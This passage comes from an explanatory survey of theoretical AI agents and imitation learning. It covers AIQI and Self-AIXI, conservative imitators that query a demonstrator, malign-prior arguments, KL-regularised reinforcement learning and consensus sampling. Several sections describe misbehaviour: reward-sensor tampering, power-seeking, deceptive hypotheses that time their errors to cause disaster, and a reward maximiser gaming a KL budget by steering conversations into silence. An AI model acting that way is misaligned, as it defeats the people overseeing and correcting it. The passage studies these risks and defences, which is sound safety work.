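The outcome can also depend on whether the agent, when it considers an action, counts that action as evidence about its later behaviour. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about this. Suppose the agent's self-model contains a timid policy with weight 0.6, which jumps one time in ten and then panics and sinks, and a bold policy with weight 0.4, which jumps nine times in ten and then swims. If the agent ignores what jumping would reveal, it gives itself a 40 per cent chance of swimming and stays where it is. If it takes jumping as a sign of boldness, the chance is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 per cent, and it jumps. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* adopts the second calculation as the one Catt and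 colleagues probably intended. That calculation would not help in the original case, where jumping reveals nothing about whether the agent will swim.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture by Catt and colleagues. It shows that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there are a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never converges to the best response to its beliefs, even though the grain of truth holds. The counterexample is contrived in that it depends on choosing the computer, which determines which self-models start with large weights, but it applies to the universal mixtures the conjecture was meant to cover. The paper also proves that agents of a related design do converge if they plan further and further ahead as time passes. A bad self-model then does less harm because each decision depends less on it.

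An agent is sometimes right to doubt that it will act as planned. A swimmer who gets cramp should stay on the island, and an agent that assumes it will carry out its plans cannot account for anything that might interfere with its actions. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here. He tried to replace the off-policy condition with a more transparent one, that the agent assigns a high enough probability to continuing to choose as it does now. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

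### Predicting the return directly

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment to work out what its predicted behaviour would earn. AIQI, the agent of Kim and Lee, does without one, because it predicts the discounted sum of future rewards directly:

R = (1 − γ) · (r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …)

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps R in that range too. AIQI simplifies R by counting only the next H rewards, which loses little if H is large enough. With γ at 0.9, everything after the 44th step contributes less than 0.01. AIQI also rounds the result down to a multiple of 1/M, so there are only M possible values to predict. With M = 10, a return of 0.537 becomes 0.5.

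The agent doesn't know the return from an action until H rewards have arrived. If H is 3, the return from step 8 depends on the rewards at steps 8, 9 and 10, so the agent doesn't yet know it at step 9. This delay complicates a natural way to learn returns, which is to write each one into the history next to the action that led to it and have a universal mixture predict the next return.

AIQI therefore inserts returns only every N steps, with N at least as large as H, and uses N predictors in rotation. With H = 3 and N = 4, the predictor for step 9 uses a history containing the returns from steps 1 and 5. The return from step 5 depends on rewards up to step 7, so it is already known by step 9. At step 10, AIQI uses another predictor, whose history contains the returns from steps 2 and 6. Every predictor receives all actions and percepts, but its hypotheses gain weight only by predicting returns.

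For each action, AIQI averages the possible returns, weighted by their predicted probabilities. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest average, and with probability τ, the exploration rate, it picks an action uniformly at random.

### What Kim and Lee proved

The theorems assume that each predictor's class contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This condition is self-referential because the returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions. Reflective oracles again provide a class that satisfies the condition.

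Kim and Lee prove that, given this grain of truth, AIQI can be configured for any ε above zero so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, with probability one. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon H of 66 steps and an interval N of at least 104. AIQI also comes within ε of AIXI's performance in the mixture environment. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

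The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions converge, so that in the long run each action is nearly the best one given how the agent will behave afterwards. That alone would not make it optimal, as the island shows. The next step uses an inequality:

shortfall now ≤ γ · (expected shortfall at the next step) + (loss from the present choice)

Applying this L times leaves a term γ^L, which is small when L is large, plus L small losses from single choices. Some of those losses occur in action sequences that AIQI would not normally take, so its predictions have to be good there too. Exploration ensures this by giving every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. The gap between N and H lets the proof follow such a sequence for several steps.

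Exploration gives very weak protection in practice. With two actions and the settings above, the proof uses sequences of up to 39 actions, and a sequence that long has a guaranteed probability of only 0.0005^39, or about 10^−129. The predictions must become accurate enough to make up for that factor. The theorem describes what happens eventually but sets no useful limit on how long it takes.

The same argument works for Self-AIXI once random exploration is added. Kim and Lee use it to prove that the agent becomes optimal to within a margin that depends on τ. The proof no longer needs the off-policy condition, but the agent's policy must still be in its own policy class. On the island, an agent with two actions and τ = 0.01 jumps in by accident about once in 200 steps, and then swims with probability 0.995. If its self-models include the same rate of accidents, one successful swim raises the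 probability it assigns to swimming from 0.4 to about 0.99. After that, it jumps on purpose whenever it can.

It also sinks by accident about once in 200 swims. If one of ten actions is fatal at every step and τ is 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. This is not a failure under the optimality theorem, which compares the agent with the best any agent could do from the same situation, because no agent can do better once it is dead. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly because earlier work showed that agents meeting stronger standards of this kind are certain to die. So an agent can do without planning and the off-policy condition, but it then has to try things at random, which can cause irreversible harm in some environments.

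### Learning from someone else's record

Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimising. A self-optimising agent becomes optimal in every environment of a class by learning from a history that another policy produced, if any policy could do so from the same history. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI is also self-optimising under an extra assumption about its self-model, which they had not shown to hold in any interesting case.

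Kim and Lee's counterexample for AIQI is a game played in rounds, with a reward only at the end of each round. A player who chooses action 1 at every step earns 1. A player who starts with action 1 and then deviates earns nothing, and a player who starts with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.2. In the history AIQI learns from, the player completes the sequence in only one in ten of the rounds that start with action 1. Starting with action 1 therefore returns 0.1 on average, so AIQI learns to prefer the small reward. It correctly predicts the return for the player in the history, but it could have earned 1 by choosing action 1 at every step itself.

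This matters if the record comes from people. In chess, an opening sacrifice that wins with perfect play may lose in most amateur games because amateurs mishandle what follows. An AIQI that learned from those games would avoid the sacrifice, even if it could have played the rest perfectly. It has a reward and is free to do better than its examples, but it judges each move by how the people in them played afterwards. To correct this, it has to act and observe its own returns.

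### AIQI in small games

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against an approximation of AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. Both programs used context tree weighting, an efficient way of averaging many models that predict from the recent past. They differed as follows:

| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
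| AIQI: horizon H, in steps | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| AIQI: levels of return M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| AIXI approximation: futures simulated per move | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Steps per run: AIQI | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps per run: AIXI approximation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI began by acting almost entirely at random. Its exploration rate then fell by 0.01 per cent of its value at each step towards a floor of 1 per cent, which takes about 46,000 steps to reach. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better than the AIXI approximation in all three games, mainly because it chose each move much faster and so got far more practice.

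That is an advantage where mistakes made in practice do little harm. Kim and Lee note that the AIXI approximation can also reach optimal play, though with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments don't test the theorem, because they set N equal to H, which removes the gap the proof relies on. They also used games in which a random move does very little harm, the setting where learning by trial and error has the greatest advantage over planning.

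### Does self-prediction create a drive for influence?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that Self-AIXI would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. The argument uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes has two bits of empowerment, while one whose actions all lead to the same outcome has none.

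Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions. It depends on how far the self-model ζ is from the optimal policy π*, and its strength is λ. They then relate this distance to a standard approximation of empowerment:

approximate empowerment = true empowerment − distance between π* and ζ

As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the distance shrinks, so the approximation rises. They conclude from this that an agent improving its policy also maximises its empowerment. They describe a choice between two regions with the same immediate reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They argue that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but an empowerment-seeker would choose the region with more options.

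The algebra does not support so strong a conclusion. When the distance reaches zero, the approximation equals the true empowerment, which may be small. The agent in the locked cell can learn to predict its own best behaviour perfectly and still have zero empowerment. A better self-model makes the measurement more accurate but gives the agent no reason to leave the cell. Hayashi and Takahashi also introduced the added term themselves. Setting λ to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI, and any other value requires the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to learn. The paper reports no experiments.

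The ordinary argument about influence is stronger, and it applies equally to agents that don't plan. If money, access or freedom from interruption helps an agent earn more reward, a policy that acquires them scores higher. An agent that learns to perform as well as AIXI will need them wherever AIXI would. This argument also supports Hayashi and Takahashi's example, because the region with more options is likely to offer more reward later.

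### Learning without planning still needs a reward

AIQI could learn to tamper with its reward sensor without working out in advance that tampering raises its reward. If a random action ever jammed the sensor at 1, high returns would follow, and its predictors would learn to expect them from that action. AIQI might also anticipate this without any such accident. A universal class of return-predictors includes programs that simulate the world and search for the best course of action, because that is one way to predict the returns a capable agent will get. ACI's hypotheses include planners for the same reason. Kim and Lee's theorem shows that the agent does not need built-in planning, but it does not rule out the agent learning predictors that plan.

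An agent that doesn't plan explicitly may also be harder to oversee. Catt and colleagues say one advantage of Self-AIXI is that people could examine its self-model separately from its model of the environment, but they add that this isn't true if a black-box predictor replaces the self-model. AIQI is defined without either model. It produces a number for each action, and anyone who wanted to know why one action scored higher would have to look inside the predictors.

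Neither agent helps decide where the reward should come from. If the reward is a person's approval, AIQI learns what earns approval. A designer who has inferred a reward from human behaviour could give it to AIQI instead of AIXI to avoid planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain, and AIQI would learn to pursue whichever reward the designer had picked. Ortega's imitator needs no reward, but someone must supply actions worth copying.

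## How safe an imitator is while it is still uncertain

Ortega's theorem limits how many mistakes an imitator makes, but not when it makes them or how much harm each one does. A driving program can learn by crashing only if it gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for worlds that never restart. When its models of the demonstrator predict different actions, it lets the demonstrator decide.

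### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The imitator starts with a list of policies, each a possible model of the demonstrator, and gives each policy π a starting weight w(π). At every step it either acts by itself or queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action. As in Ortega's design, the imitator's own actions are not evidence:

w(π | history) ∝ w(π) · Π π(aₖ | history before k), over the steps k at which the demonstrator chose

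The imitator then ranks the policies by weight and keeps a top set. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more policies. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and it queries with whatever probability is left over:

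P(imitator takes a itself) = min π(a | history), over the top set

P(query) = θ = 1 − Σ(a) min π(a | history)

Suppose an imitator of a bookkeeper has three models of what the bookkeeper does with a certain kind of invoice:

| Model | Weight | Pay | Hold | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lowest value | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

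If α is 0.001, all three models are in the top set. The imitator pays with probability 0.5, holds with probability 0.2 and asks the bookkeeper with probability 0.3. It never deletes the invoice by itself, whereas an imitator that drew its action from the weighted average would delete it three times in a thousand. If α is 0.05, model C drops out of the top set and the probability of asking the bookkeeper falls to 0.1.

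While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. Its uncertainty determines when it gets more examples, whereas people schedule ACI's supervised stages.

### What the theorems guarantee

The demonstrator's true policy has to be on the list, with some starting weight w. Cohen and colleagues first prove that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this bound is 99.9 per cent.

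The second result limits the queries. With |A| for the number of actions,

expected Σ θ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the query probability θ has to shrink towards zero. The number of queries can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The cube appears because the models' disagreement shrinks only when new evidence arrives, which happens only with probability θ. When the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's, and the cubes of the differences have a finite sum.

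While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator takes an action a on its own with probability at most π(a), the demonstrator's probability. With probability θ it asks, and the demonstrator then takes a with probability π(a), so the total probability of a is at most (1 + θ) · π(a). Multiplying these bounds over all steps gives the safety result. The probability of a whole course of events is at most its probability under the demonstrator times the product of the factors 1 + θ. If θ were 0.5 for ten steps and zero afterwards, that product would be about 58, and a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator would have a chance of at most about one in 17 million.

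This step assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A client who accepts bad advice from a person but not from a machine would violate this assumption.

The theorem has to allow for unlucky runs in which querying lasts much longer than expected, and this makes the general bound much weaker. Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and let P_d(B) be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

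t²s / (27 · W(x)³), with x³ = t²s / (27 · P_d(B))

Here W(x) is the number that satisfies W · e^W = x, and it grows roughly like a logarithm. As B becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the bound falls towards zero, but very slowly. Because θ never exceeds 1, the probability at most doubles at each step, which gives a second, trivial limit. Suppose there are two actions, w = 1/2 and α = 0.005, and the aim is to keep the probability of B below 1 per cent. The theorem then improves on the trivial limit only after about 300 billion steps.

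Ortega's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w. If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit in the length of the true policy multiplies s by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations. If at each step half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, each demonstration doubles the weight of the true policy, and ten raise it about a thousandfold. The demonstrations help much less if each wrong model mispredicts at a different step.

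### A travel agency with fussy clients

In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the imitator does far better than the theorems guarantee. An agent at an expensive travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves for good once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the correct one. If a client always wants a feature, omitting it once is enough to make them leave.

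With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

The small α makes the imitator very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model gave one recommendation a probability of 22 per cent. Another model, with only about one four-millionth of the weight, gave it 11 per cent, and the imitator used the lower figure.

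If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ in this example to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps anyway, so the bound does not explain the good result. That result also comes from a world where the designers had included the true demonstrator in the list of models.

### What the imitator needs from people

Cohen and colleagues concede that, outside such examples, the list will rarely contain an exact model of a person. They think it plausible that an imitator would stay safe if its best approximate model did, but they have not proved it. A designer also needs an estimate of w to choose α, and they offer no general way to get one. If α is too large, the true policy can drop out of the top set, and taking the lowest probability in that set then no longer protects anyone.

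The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator requests help, and able to act in time. A passenger, for example, can't take over a car within half a second. Like Ortega's agent, the imitator inherits the demonstrator's mistakes.

Agents that pursue a reward can use the same idea. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes agents that mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm but ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions from online learning theory, there is an agent of this kind whose average loss and share of steps spent asking for help both shrink to zero, even where catastrophes are possible.

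### Hypotheses that wait for the right moment

An imitator's list of models could include one that predicts the demonstrator perfectly for years and then predicts something disastrous when the error matters. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal mixture may give such models a lot of weight, and Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

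A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Suppose a civilisation there wants to influence other universes and works out that some of them contain predictors that use the universal mixture. It could generate streams of data like the ones those predictors receive, and insert a false item at a point where someone will act on the prediction. The program "run this universe and read off that stream" would then match the demonstrator's record and keep its weight in the mixture. At that point it would predict an action that serves the civilisation, such as building an AI that works for it.

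Wyeth was sceptical at first but took the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the other one Adversaria. The true hypothesis has to specify Predictoria's laws and also where in Predictoria the data come from. Specifying that location takes extra bits because the universal mixture does not favour hypotheses in which it runs on a computer. It treats data from the inside of a star as no less likely than data from a robot's camera. Adversaria's civilisation would target only decision makers, so its program can leave out most of the bits that specify the location. If this saves 60 bits and specifying Adversaria's own laws adds 50, the false hypothesis starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the true one. If those laws add 70 bits, the ratio is reversed. Wyeth says it is not clear whether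 the saving is larger than the addition.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think the argument fails. The civilisation has to pick the right world and the right place in it by chance, so specifying that location adds to the length of its program too. If the idea of an "important and exploitable world" shortens the specification, another program can use that idea directly. The hypothesis "the data come from a random important world" is then simpler than "the data come from beings who are imitating a random important world".

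Wyeth similarly accepts that if the program has to include a written definition of intelligence, pointing straight at the predictor is simpler than inventing Adversaria. The false hypothesis gains only if simulating a universe where intelligence evolves takes a shorter program than writing the definition down. He adds that life there must evolve early, since late moments take more bits to specify, and that its civilisation must have enormous computing power and care about universes it can never visit. He concludes that the universal mixture "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems reasonable, though it rests on judgements about program lengths that nobody can measure.

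Bounds on prediction error do not show that an imitator is safe while it is still uncertain. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader appealed to the limit on total error, and another correctly replied that deceptive hypotheses stay well within it because their errors can be strategically timed. The simplest argument in Cohen and Hutter is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. The reply weakens this argument too, because a hypothesis that has imitated humans very well on all the data so far can still do so very poorly later.

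Cohen and Hutter have a better answer to a related worry, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A very good predictor might contain a part that decides what to think about, and this part might try to seize the world's resources to make its predictions more accurate. They reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which those choices affect nothing else explains this experience as well as one that adds a rule for how they alter a computer on Earth, and it is simpler. By Occam's razor, the part would therefore have no reason to think it could affect the world. This argument applies to a part that wants only to get the present prediction right, not to a hypothesis that errs on purpose.

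### What deception would cost the conservative imitator

The conservative imitator does not have to know which of its hypotheses are deceptive. Suppose a deceptive model predicts that the bookkeeper will delete the accounts, and the true model rules this out. The lowest probability that the models assign to deletion is then zero, so the imitator asks the bookkeeper instead. The bookkeeper does something else, and the deceptive model loses all its weight.

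A deceptive model can have a small influence when the demonstrator acts at random. Suppose the bookkeeper pays or holds with equal probability, and a deceptive model predicts "pay" with certainty. The imitator pays with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks the bookkeeper, who pays half the time. The probability of paying therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the most that the factor 1 + θ allows. The deceptive model can't make the imitator do something the bookkeeper would never do.

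The main drawback is the number of queries, as Christiano objected in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the design. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of which is correct, and each of the others errs on a different decision. The models then disagree at every decision, so the imitator has to ask about N times. Christiano thought a correct model of a person might start with a weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of queries absurd.

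Cohen called this case preposterous as a description of the real world, because most wrong models would fail early and in large groups. The ratio between the weight of the deceptive models and the weight of the true one still matters. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for a demonstrator who never acts at random. Let ε be an upper limit on the total weight of the deceptive models and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The imitator acts when the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or when no model predicts the other. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. It makes on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries, which is roughly a thousand if ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million.

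Christiano agreed that this settled how the queries scale in Kosoy's case, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised to find the intended one 100 bits longer than a deceptive one. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a much longer one. A deceptive reasoner might work out a compressed description of a person this way.

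They did not resolve their disagreement about how often the imitator would have to ask. The protection against deceptive models holds either way, provided that the true model is on the list and α is small enough, but an imitator that needs 2¹⁰⁰ answers is useless.

### A Bayesian imitator as a restraint on a reward maximiser

Developers often want a system to do better than its demonstrators, so they train it to earn reward and limit how far it may move from an imitator. They commonly train language models this way, using a model trained to predict text as the imitator. The limit is usually on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator's behaviour, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). If the imitator gives an action one chance in 1,000, making that action certain produces a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the system might take an action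 that the imitator would never take.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a reward maximiser close to an imitator is an unreliable restraint when the imitator is Bayesian. Suppose a company's treasurer would never send its reserves to an unknown account. An imitator that has not seen a similar situation can't rule out this transfer, and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The reward maximiser can then make the transfer every time with a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the treasurer is infinite.

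Their main theorem concerns unprecedented events. Take any program ν in the mixture and build a second program, ν′, which copies ν until some event E happens for the first time. After that, ν′ searches for a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and follows it. The second program is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

Here U is the utility function being maximised, v is the value the search aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. When E happens, about 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight is on the prediction that the demonstrator will start maximising reward. The agent can therefore switch to that behaviour with a total penalty of about Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 20, the penalty is about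 14 nats, which over a million actions averages 0.000014 nats per action.

An ACI agent draws its policies at random, so it would follow a hypothesis with a millionth of the weight only about once in a million draws. A reward maximiser, by contrast, looks for that hypothesis because of the reward it brings.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of data does not appear in Δ, and it matters only because more simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Part of the reason is that a short description can pick out a very distant moment, such as step 10¹⁰⁰. They compare an adult's second month of life with their most recent one, in which unprecedented things still happen and many of them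 are easy to describe. They also point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting total variation distance, another standard way to compare probabilities, instead of the divergence can make things worse. The only actions that become more likely are then ones that maximise reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

### The teacher who said nothing

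To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a version of Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral was both the student and the imitator. The teacher earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model, and had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The trained teachers used most of their budget early to move the conversation to a point where both sides said nothing. Continuing the silence used very little more, and each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

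A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
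|---|---|---|
| Original against 10 nats | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original against 20 nats | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Developers who watch the average divergence per token would therefore miss the problem, because that average falls as the conversation gets longer.

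The experiment supports the claim that a reward maximiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, even within a small KL budget. It does not test the theorem, because no unprecedented event set off the change and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. There were also only three usable runs at each budget, after the team discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had not learned to get much reward.

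Neural imitators can also fail in the opposite direction, by being overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to imitate the control of a robot hand became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations, where they should have become less certain. The penalty for departing from the imitator then pulled the learning agent towards bad guesses and made its training unstable. Using Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the data, fixed this. An overconfident network leaves a reward maximiser less to exploit, but a cautious imitator that relies on one gets no warning that it should ask for help.

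### Using the lowest probability as the restraint

Cohen and colleagues address this by measuring divergence from the conservative imitator instead. While the true policy is in the top set, the conservative imitator gives every action at most the probability the demonstrator gives it. A policy's divergence from this imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the treasurer would never send the reserves abroad, any policy that might do so has infinite divergence, in unprecedented situations as well as ordinary ones. Where the models disagree so much that no action stays within the limit, the agent has to stop or ask for help.

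The remedy protects best against actions the demonstrator would never take. An action the demonstrator would take once in 22,000 times still incurs a penalty of only 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues accept that the restraint would rule out some superhuman performance, and expect "decently-superhuman" results at best. They could not test the idea because nobody knows how to efficiently compute the lowest probability over all serious models. They mention using a small group of trained models, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

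*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method of this kind that developers can run. It uses k existing models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, but it doesn't require knowing which ones. In each round it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. It therefore never accepts an answer that s of the models would never give, even if the other models strongly favour it.

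Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. A larger R makes the method abstain less often but raises this limit. If the method accepts an answer in 10 per cent of rounds, increasing R from 10 to 50 reduces abstentions from 35 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, but makes the limit five times as high. The guarantee doesn't require an exact model of a demonstrator, but it does require several safe models that give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

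*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that never abstains. It reports a safety rate five times that of consensus sampling at similar speed, as long as fewer than half of the models are unsafe. The variant suits a service that has to answer every request. Abstaining may be better before an irreversible decision, because it leaves time to ask someone.

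## New situations and better-than-human performance: the evidence from trained models

An imitator that asks for help whenever it is unsure stays close to what its demonstrators would have done. A separate question is whether an imitator can cope with cases no demonstrator faced, or do some things better than any demonstrator could.

The two-step view predicts that a reward should carry over to new situations and let the agent outdo its teachers wherever it plans better than they did, while a policy learned from examples is reliable only near those examples. On the one-step view, an imitator that favours simple hypotheses should also extend to new cases, because the shortest program that fits many varied examples is usually the rule behind them. It should go wrong only where several simple rules fit the examples. The one-step view is less definite about whether the imitator will surpass its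 teacher. Pyinya expects it to, but Ortega's theorem defines success as agreement with the demonstrator.

As with Ortega's sums, an imitator can answer new cases only if it induces the rule behind its teacher's actions rather than copying the actions themselves. Inducing the rule is also the only way it could outperform its teacher. Suppose a clerk has added up 1,000 invoices and made a random slip in 50 of them. An imitator that induces the rule learns addition and a 5 per cent rate of slips. If it always gives the most probable total, it leaves out the slips and adds better than the clerk.

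### Training under one rule and testing under another

Developers train most language models in stages. The network first learns to predict a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example answers, which is a form of imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that receive high reward more likely.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared these last two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24. Under the rules stated in the prompts, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training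 and as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer, gave a reward and returned comments so that the model could try again.

These are the success rates under the rules that the model had not trained on, with navigation scored step by step:

| Task | At the start | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
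| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The imitator failed because every training prompt gave the same rule, so "count a jack as 10" fitted the examples just as well as "count a jack as the prompt directs". Pyinya's agent had the same problem, since "avoid punishment" and "obey the law" fitted its training equally well.

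But the reward could not separate these two policies either, since both received the same reward for a correct answer under the training rule. Reinforcement learning's advantage here therefore cannot come from better information about the goal. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning did less damage to skills the model already had. Before fine-tuning, the text navigator chose correctly in 80.8 per cent of steps under the unfamiliar rule, and fine-tuning destroyed that ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes the related criticism that many such comparisons measure whether training preserves old abilities, not whether it creates new ones. It adds that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned without long written reasoning, so their examples showed little of how an expert gets from the rule to the answer.

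Reinforcement learning also needed imitation first. Chu and colleagues found that it improved the model only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in a stable format.

### Giving imitation as much data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier comparisons had given the imitating model too little to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem worked about as well in mathematics but less well on the other tasks.

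However, reinforcement learning had made eight attempts at each problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the imitator's data in stages. With about 39,000 solutions, to match the number of correct attempts, imitation came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. It did equally well once they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts. The wrong solutions may have helped because many of their steps were right. The imitator did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of the solutions in its data came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model.

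The team had another model label the methods in each solution to find out what the extra data added. The model found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models then used those methods more often on unfamiliar tasks. The one-step view predicts something like this, because varied examples rule out more of the wrong rules.

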